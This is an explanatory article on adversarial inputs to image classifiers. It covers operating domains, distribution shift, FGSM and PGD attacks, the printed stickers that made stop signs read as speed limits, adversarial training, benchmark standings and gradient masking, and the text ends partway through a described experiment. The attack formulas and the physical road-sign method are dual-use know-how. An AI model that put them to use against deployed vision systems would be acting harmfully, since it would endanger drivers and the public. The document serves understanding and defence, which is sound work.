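# Adversarial inputs and the unknown limits of the environments in which learned systems work

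## What it means for a learned system to work only in some environments

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Spam filters, speech transcription programs and the cameras that read road signs for drivers mostly work this way. Such a system can be right almost every time on inputs that resemble its examples and still fail on inputs that a person would find no harder.

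An adversarial input (or adversarial example) is one that somebody constructs to make a learned system err, often by changing an ordinary input very slightly. Since about 2014, researchers have produced them for deep neural networks, the type of learned system behind most image recognition, and a person often can't see any difference in the altered picture. These inputs matter beyond security because they show that a failure can lie very close to an input the system handles well. Since nobody wrote the system's rules, there is no list of where it fails. Anyone who wants to put such a system in a car or a hospital has to investigate where it works.

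### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a learned system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Road-sign classifiers are a well-documented example. For a public competition, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, cut out and labelled the signs in about ten hours of video recorded from a car on German roads. The collection has 51,840 pictures in 43 classes.

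The winning entry was a committee of neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network a labelled picture, compares its answer with the label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. The program repeats this for every picture in the collection, and goes through the collection many times (about 25 for the winning networks). The result is a fixed function from pictures to sign names. The winning networks took in colour pictures of 48 by 48 pixels, so each picture is a list of 6,912 numbers, or a point in a space of 6,912 dimensions. The function divides that space into 43 regions, and the surface where the answer changes is called the decision boundary. Training, rather than a person, determines where the boundary runs. It separates most of the examples, but they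 barely constrain its position in parts of the space far from any of them.

Developers hold back some pictures as a test set to measure how well the function does on pictures it was not trained on. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. Stallkamp and colleagues held back a quarter of their collection. A car passing one sign produces dozens of similar frames, so they put all the pictures of the same physical sign in either the training set or the test set. The best entry got 99.46% of the 12,630 test pictures right. Human volunteers averaged 98.84%, and the best of them reached 99.22%.

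A computer that outscores people on a test of reading road signs may still not read road signs better in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains what can be concluded from such a score. A test measures the average error over n test items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ a penalty for getting it wrong. People want to know the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over everything the same source could produce. The measured error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test data played no part in building the model, the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

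*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates how many independent samples are enough to test a detector of no-entry signs at airports, using a standard inequality: n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Here n is the number of samples, ε is the tolerated gap between measured and true error, and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger gap. For a gap of 1.2 percentage points and a chance of one in a thousand, n must be at least 26,393. The German test set is smaller than that, and it has thirty pictures of each sign, so it contains only 421 separate signs.

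A bigger test set of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to other conditions. The training distribution is the pattern of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the examples come. In the German case, the examples come from daytime drives in March, October and November 2010, with one model of camera. The organisers also discarded signs with fewer than thirty frames, and then classes with fewer than nine signs, which reduced the number of classes from 70 to 43. So 99.46% is an estimate for common German signs on drives like those, not for signs at night, in July, in Portugal or in the 27 discarded classes. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs met in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume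 there will be none.

### Why a bridge is different

An engineer designing a bridge starts from the traffic it has to carry and uses the strength of the steel to calculate how much weight it can bear. The posted weight limit comes from that calculation. Hand-written programs are similar. If a programmer writes a routine to convert dates between 1900 and 2099, those limits are written in the code, and someone can trace a wrong answer for 1987 to a faulty line. In both cases, a reviewer can check the written reasoning that connects the purpose to the limits, although bridges still collapse under loads that nobody considered and hand-written programs still contain many mistakes.

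Requirements engineers write that argument as D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the assumptions D about the environment hold and the system behaves as S describes, then it meets the requirements R. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) traces the trouble with learned systems to S and D. S is incomplete because the behaviour comes from data, and D often stays implicit in whatever conditions held when someone collected the data.

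*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model meant to infer a helicopter's weight from its flight parameters. The developers cannot specify the right output for a given input because no obvious relationship connects the two. They therefore require the average error across flights to stay below a threshold, which guarantees nothing about any single flight. Pai explains that the assurance rules for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoid giving it a failure probability and instead demand a rigorous process for finding and removing mistakes. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to want a probability as well.

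Better engineers would not have avoided this problem. Developers usually turn to learning because they cannot write the specification. For example, nobody can state in terms of pixels what every stop sign looks like.

### Written domain, training coverage and reliable region

Developers can still list the conditions in which they intend the system to operate. This list is called the operational design domain, or ODD. For automated driving, the standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD can be very short. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives one for a railway image model that limits brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement of the part in the picture (five millimetres).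 An ODD is always a summary because no one can list every situation.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a road-sign reader for "German roads, daylight, light rain", but trained it on footage from dry days, with a few dusk drives included by accident. The quoted phrase is the written domain. The training data covers a different region, consisting of images like those in the footage. The reliable region is the set of inputs on which the reader performs to the required standard, whether or not anyone knows its limits. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a strict version of this region, called "model scope", as the set of all inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) equals the true answer.

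A clear speed-limit sign on a dry noon lies in all three regions. A Chinese road sign, to borrow an example from Hodge and colleagues, lies in none. The interesting inputs are the ones on which the regions disagree:

| Picture shown to the reader | In the written domain? | Like the training data? | Read correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-of-way sign in glare, its yellow centre washed out | yes | yes | no |
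| Stop sign in light rain | yes | no | yes |
| Rare warning sign, almost absent from the footage | yes | no | no |
| Speed-limit sign at dusk | no | yes | yes |
| Speed-limit sign at dusk, blurred by motion | no | yes | no |
| Stop sign at night, well lit by headlights | no | no | yes |

The washed-out sign is a real case. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the winning entry's errors to a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which the networks misread in overexposed frames but people had no trouble with. This kind of mismatch is dangerous because the manufacturer has promised that the reader works in those conditions, and nothing in the data indicated that it would fail. The stop sign at night is a less harmful mismatch, because a car that switches the reader off after sunset just loses some correct answers.

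These mismatches can be large. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) specified a domain for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing, with ranges for the aircraft's distance and angles. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training pictures in the public dataset fell inside those ranges, and the team discarded the rest before training. The network erred on about 20% of 2,212 test pictures. The paper's figures imply an error rate of roughly 22% on the fifth or so of test pictures outside the ranges and just under 20% on those inside, so the written boundary had very little to do with where the network failed. All the pictures were synthetic images of landing approaches, and the standard for locating the runway was strict, so the result may not carry over to other boundaries, such as the one between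 day and night.

There may be no sharp boundary between the conditions in which a learned system is reliable and those in which it isn't. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes and brightened the test pictures step by step. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The point at which the network stops being reliable depends on the accuracy someone needs.

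Engineers can read the written domain and use statistics on the training data to get some idea of its coverage, but they cannot inspect the reliable region directly. Mapping it would require the correct answer for every possible input, which would make the network unnecessary. Engineers therefore use substitutes. One is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those the system trained on. It is a form of runtime monitor, a component that checks during use whether the system is still within the conditions it was built for. Guérin and colleagues object that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would reject the legible stop sign in light rain and accept the washed-out right-of-way sign.

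### An adversary, or a changed world

A trained network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its mistakes are systematic. Pai writes its probability of failure as

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr(x),

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often x turns up. The network fixes the first factor. The environment supplies the second, and it can change while the network stays exactly as it was.

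The environment often changes without anyone intending it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The mix of pictures changes, though the correct answer for each picture stays the same. An out-of-focus camera or more fog than the designers planned for has a similar effect. Something the network has no class for may also appear, such as a newly introduced sign.

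An adversary changes Pr(x) by deliberately finding and presenting an input where 1_f(x) is 1. In laboratory work, the attacker usually has a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed to an ordinary input under a stated measure of distance (for instance, no pixel may change by more than a few shades). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still answers correctly after the strongest attack tried within that budget. The field also includes tampering with training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life in which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

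Both routes to failure depend on which inputs the network gets wrong. A change of weather shifts many inputs at once and exposes broad areas where the network is weak, while an attacker needs only one input that fails. A particular pattern of stickers that nobody has ever put on a stop sign adds almost nothing to the failure probability on ordinary roads, and a random test will not contain it. A network can therefore score 99% even if nearly every test picture is a tiny change away from one it gets wrong.

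The network's good behaviour depends on which inputs it happens to receive. Adversarial inputs may well pose little everyday risk to a driver whom nobody is trying to attack, because they are artificial, but one has to check whether ordinary traffic ever produces inputs that cause similar failures. Specialists disagree about how to classify adversarial inputs. Guérin and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the forms of out-of-distribution data, while Dario and colleagues, with Guérin among them, count them as errors inside the training distribution. The altered picture still looks like a training picture to a person, though no natural process would be likely to produce it.

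### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A single successful attack shows that a system can fail, but not how common such failures are or whether the same attack works on other systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems that read traffic signs. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but this success did not generalise across systems. A failed attack proves even less, because a stronger attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

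A certificate is a mathematical proof that a given network's answer cannot change within a stated distance of a given input. It rules out every attack within that distance, including those using methods nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover mud on the sign if the mud changes the picture by more than that. Pai's figure of 26,393 samples is conditional in the same way. It holds only if the samples are independent and come from a representative distribution, and nobody can check that from the calculation.

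Benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare models, contain only examples their makers collected. They are the easiest way to measure how often a model is wrong, and they can cover new places and weather if someone photographs them. Hardt warns that benchmark results often transfer poorly to the real world.

Records of systems in use come from the real world, which gives a crash report an authority that no laboratory result has. But to turn ten misread signs into a failure rate, an investigator has to know how many similar signs the system read correctly, and the records seldom include that. They also don't cover places where nobody has used the system. A road-sign reader that has never been used in heavy fog will have no recorded failures there, even if it can't read signs in fog.

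## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers

Since random tests miss adversarial inputs, researchers have to go looking for them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the hunt into an optimisation problem. Write a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and pick a wrong class l. The task is to find the smallest change r for which the network puts x + r in class l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. For a neural network that problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the team minimised a stand-in:

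c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the wrong answer l, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The search uses a standard optimisation routine to minimise the objective, and repeats this with different values of c to find a very small change that still makes the network answer l.

The attack worked on every picture the team tried. The networks included several small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection into a thousand classes. The team also attacked a network with about a billion adjustable numbers that had learned from ten million YouTube images. The average change to AlexNet's pictures was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital picture. In a randomly chosen sample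 that the team published, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random noise does far less damage than the changes found by the search. The team added so much noise to some MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The search found changes about a sixteenth as large that reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 0%.

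The altered pictures also fooled other networks, more often when the changes were larger. The team split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. The effect was weak for the smallest changes that fooled a network from the first half, which caused a network from the second half to misclassify 5.9% of pictures, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise, and a differently shaped network trained on the first half got 98% wrong. These errors therefore aren't just accidents of one training run, and an attacker who can't see inside a network can train a substitute, attack that, and have some hope that the errors carry over.

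### The fast gradient sign method

The 2013 search is slow because it runs an optimiser many times for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation. Training already calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's adjustable numbers, and the same procedure can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the gradient, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where J is the loss, θ the adjustable numbers, x the picture and y its correct label. The gradient has one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. If gᵢ is positive, raising that value makes the network's answer worse.

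For a small change η, the new loss is roughly

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢηᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, with no pixel value changing by more than ε. This limit on the largest single change is the most common perturbation budget in the field. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. The most that gᵢηᵢ can reach is ε·|gᵢ|, and it gets there when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every value gives

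η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after this change. On an ImageNet photograph, altering pixels by the smallest step an 8-bit image can store was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

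### Why random testing misses these errors

Even a classifier with no hidden layers is vulnerable to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. Such a classifier computes a score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, from the pixel values xᵢ and fixed weights wᵢ, and chooses between the digits by whether the score is above or below a threshold. Adding η to the picture shifts the score by Σ wᵢηᵢ. If the attacker can change each of n pixel values by up to ε, and the average size of a weight is m, the score can shift by as much as εmn.

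Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. With three colours per pixel, it has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each value by 8/255, or eight brightness levels. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the small contributions add up:

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

If the signs are random, about half the contributions cancel the other half. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

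√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

The aligned and random patterns change every value by the same amount, and a person would have trouble telling them apart. But the shift from the aligned pattern grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from the random one grows only with the square root of that number, so here the aligned shift is 388 times as large.

Suppose the score clears the threshold by 1. An aligned change can shift the score by 47. A random change would have to land more than eight standard deviations from its average in the right direction to cross the threshold, which happens about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. Even an attacker who gets only 51% of the signs right shifts the score by 0.94, nearly enough to cross. A tester who added random noise to a million pictures would conclude that the classifier was stable, which is true for random noise but not for aligned changes.

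Training with random noise does not protect networks from these attacks either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognize digits in images with random noise as large as the changes allowed to the attacker. These networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, close to the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Real networks are not linear, so the arithmetic is only a guide to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one, which counts against linearity as the full explanation of adversarial inputs. The cause is still in dispute, but in every experiment described so far, changing an input in a chosen direction affected the classifier more than changing it in a random one.

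### Projected gradient descent

If the loss bends, then the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what happens at the edge of the budget. A better attack takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and steps again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced a version of this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and made it the standard test, under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step is

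xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, L is the loss and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge. Suppose that a pixel value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value may then wander anywhere from 92 to 108, and if a step takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester runs it from several such points and keeps the worst result. (The name says "descent" because the attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

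Projected gradient descent (PGD) was not guaranteed to find the worst change available. The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, and the attack can get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their runs might have missed an isolated higher peak.

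### Printed pictures and stickers on road signs

These attacks feed exact pixel values into a network. A camera adds blur, noise and changes of angle and light, any of which might wipe out a delicate pattern. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each setting, they chose 102 pictures at random and printed the altered and unaltered versions side by side on an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead.

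With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 16 brightness levels, the network classified 36.4% of the photographed altered pictures correctly, against 79.8% of the photographed originals. The camera made almost no difference to the altered pictures, since accuracy on the digital files was 36.3%. A many-step attack was far stronger on the digital files, cutting accuracy to 1.0%, but after printing and photographing, accuracy rose to 60.0%, against 71.1% for the originals. The team suggested that many-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys. Choosing pictures that the network had misclassified very confidently in digital form didn't make the errors more likely to persist. For another many-step attack, photography undid 60% of the errors in those pictures, against 40% in pictures chosen at random.

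None of these attacks made any allowance for the camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed one that did, and aimed it at road signs. The attack looks for a single pattern δ that works across many views of a sign, by minimising

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, such as patches shaped like graffiti. The first term keeps the pattern small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss for the attacker's chosen wrong answer y\* over real and artificially varied photographs, and Tᵢ moves and turns the pattern to match the sign in each.

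The team built two classifiers to attack. They trained one to recognize 17 kinds of American sign, and it scored 91% on its test set. They trained the other on the German collection described earlier, with American stop signs swapped in, and it scored 95.7%. For the stationary tests, the team photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier labeled the sign as the speed limit that the attacker had chosen.

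| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

With 15 photographs per row, one photograph changes a result by almost seven percentage points, so small differences in the stationary column mean little. The graffiti stickers failed to fool the classifier in five photographs, four of them taken from five feet away, where a car would have little time left to act on a correct reading.

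The conditions favoured the attacker. The team had full access to both networks, drove on a straight track, and cropped each picture around the sign by hand. With less careful automatic cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although the classifiers gave a wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A car also has to use a detector to find the sign before reading it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. The experiments show that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier as distance and angle change, but they don't give a success rate for cars on the road.

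### Training against the attack

The obvious defence is to put attacked pictures, with their correct labels, into the training set. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small scale. With the fast gradient sign method it became cheap, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit network's error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote down what such training should aim for:

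min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes within the budget, and E is the average over the training distribution. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the change that most worsens the network's performance on a given picture. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing the adjustable numbers so that even the worst change does little harm. If the whole expression were close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the network on pictures from that distribution.

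Adversarial training approximates this in a loop. The program takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD on each against the current network, adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the attacked versions, and repeats with the next batch. A classical theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst-case picture to improve the network, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

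The inner attack has to be strong. Mądry's team found that networks trained on large single-step changes learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 12/255 classified 80.23% of ordinary pictures correctly and 0.00% of strongly attacked ones. The network also has to be large. When Mądry's team trained very small networks against PGD, they gave the same answer to every picture, though networks of that size could learn the ordinary task well.

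On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which had a budget of 0.3. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was much harder. The network scored 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. The same design with ordinary training scored 95.2% on ordinary pictures, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on them by about eight points.

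### Benchmark standings in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained entries with the best networks trained only for ordinary accuracy. The newest entry dated from 2024, so the same networks led the board in 2025 and in mid-2026:

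| Benchmark and budget per pixel value | Most robust network, ordinary pictures | Most robust network, attacked pictures | Best ordinary network, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design, because the top ordinary networks are often of a different type from the robust ones. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A leaderboard may go two years without new entries because progress has stalled or because people have stopped submitting, and readers can't tell which from the standings.

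Much of the rise on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 75% went along with more data and more computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what these buy. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make hundreds of millions more. Their best network trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71%, when the previous record was about 71%. They also trained hundreds of smaller networks and fitted the results to a formula:

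loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. The team estimated the constants A, B, α, β and E from the results. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but the loss cannot fall below E. With unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what the team's best network used. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the team's results and assume that training methods stay the same.

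The predicted ceiling of 90% led three members of the team to try classifying the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had changed what they showed. Some no longer showed anything clear, and others clearly showed the wrong thing, such as an animal of another class. Excluding these 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

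Three colleagues are a small panel, and the agreement with the formula may be partly luck. But the finding weakens the benchmark's underlying assumption that any change within 8/255 leaves the correct answer unchanged. Part of the missing 25 points seems to be due to a fault in the test, though most of it is due to pictures that people classify correctly and the network doesn't.

### Why a failed attack proves little

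A robust accuracy of 75% means only that four particular attacks failed on three-quarters of the test pictures, and gradient-based attacks are especially prone to failing even when the network is fragile. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the picture reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel value now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking, and the network behind the rounding step may be just as fragile as before.

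In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, excluding those that came with certificates. Seven relied on one of three forms of masking. Some included a step with no usable gradient, like the rounding above. Some changed the picture or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Others passed the picture through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

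They built an attack for each form. If a step in the defence has no gradient, the attacker runs the defence normally on the forward pass, and on the backward pass treats that step as if it had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many iterations. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If it uses long chains of calculation, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain. These attacks are adaptive, meaning that they are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, all within the limits that the defenders had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, held at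 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the network beats one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.

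For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit can replace it with plain grey, so if a network seems to survive, the attack has only failed to find an input that works. Developers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objected that some defences that mask their gradients show none of the signs. The paper that introduced the signs had already warned that they might not cover every case. Newer tools such as *Auto-ART* (2026) run checks of this kind automatically before the main evaluation. This catches careless mistakes, but passing the checks still doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

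Even without deliberate masking, a network's measured accuracy depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one type of network scored 51.31% against fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by about nine points.

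Some researchers have looked for better evidence in how an attack progresses, such as how fast the loss rises from step to step. Durgule (2026) tested this idea in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, using a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. One copy was trained against a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and another against 0.2. Their loss curves under attack looked almost the same, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, the first copy's robust accuracy was 8.35% and the second's was 68.24%. Durgule concludes that such curves do not measure robustness on their own.

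Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two copies also had similar robust accuracy, 72.98% and 75.26%. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the curves than it looks. Their similarity was consistent with the copies' robustness at that budget, but it did not predict their behaviour at twice the budget. The clearer result is that the first copy's robust accuracy fell from 72.98% to 8.35% when the budget doubled. This result comes from one small design and one dataset, but Mądry and colleagues saw a similar drop on MNIST just beyond the budget they had trained for. Adversarial training appears to extend the region of correct answers only about as far as the training attack reached.

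A network that resists one kind of change to an image may not resist another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Its new attack was clearly stronger than the standard attack of this kind in 8 of 18 settings and level with it in 9. With 20 pixels open to change, one network trained against few-pixel changes kept about 75% of its answers under some attacks and about 35% under others. Another network, trained to resist small changes to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, kept less than 10% under the strongest attacks when the attacker could freely change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels.

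## Experiments on why small changes alter the answer

The attacks described so far expose errors but not their causes. Knowing the causes would suggest whether more data, a larger network or different training could remove the errors, which would help anyone deciding where to use a network. Researchers have proposed that networks make these errors because they add up many small contributions, use real patterns too faint for people to see, pack many concepts into few neurons, or rely on shortcuts such as surface texture. Several of these causes may apply to the same network. Most of the experiments show that a cause can produce adversarial inputs, which is easier than showing that it produces most of them.

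### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up. These changes do add up, but so does genuine evidence for the right answer. Nakkiran (2019) demonstrates this in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* with the task of telling all-white pictures from all-black ones. Each picture has 3,072 values, coded as +1 for white and −1 for black, with random noise of up to 0.1 on each value. A linear classifier that adds up the values gives a white picture a score of about 3,072, and an attacker who can change each value by 0.01 can lower that score by only about 31. This classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value.

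Nakkiran then trained a neural network on 10,000 of these pictures, about a tenth of them mislabelled. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the training pictures, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test picture. A network can fit both a white picture labelled "black" and the nearby white pictures labelled "white" only if its answer changes over very short distances.

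A linear classifier can be robust, and a network can become brittle when its decision boundary curves too much. The task is artificial, and it doesn't show that wrong labels cause much of the sensitivity to small changes in real photographs. Still, linearity seems to explain why small changes can add up, but not why a network is sensitive to particular combinations of them.

### Patterns that people do not see

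Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the sensitive directions correspond to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number that one can calculate from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a task with two classes, where the correct answer y is +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

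which means that on average it points towards the right answer. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ within the attacker's budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but a small adversarial change can make it misleading. In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas described one as "a pattern that gives away the true class, but is very faint". Suppose a fine pattern is one brightness level stronger in pictures of cats and one level weaker in pictures of dogs. A network that uses the pattern will do better on both training and test pictures, so ordinary training encourages its use. An attacker who can change each pixel by two levels can reverse the pattern without a person noticing.

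The team tested this idea by training a network on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they chose a wrong class, and altered the picture slightly until the network gave that class. The change was tiny, equivalent to about two brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly.
3. They relabelled the altered picture with the wrong class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "frog", though it still looked like a dog.
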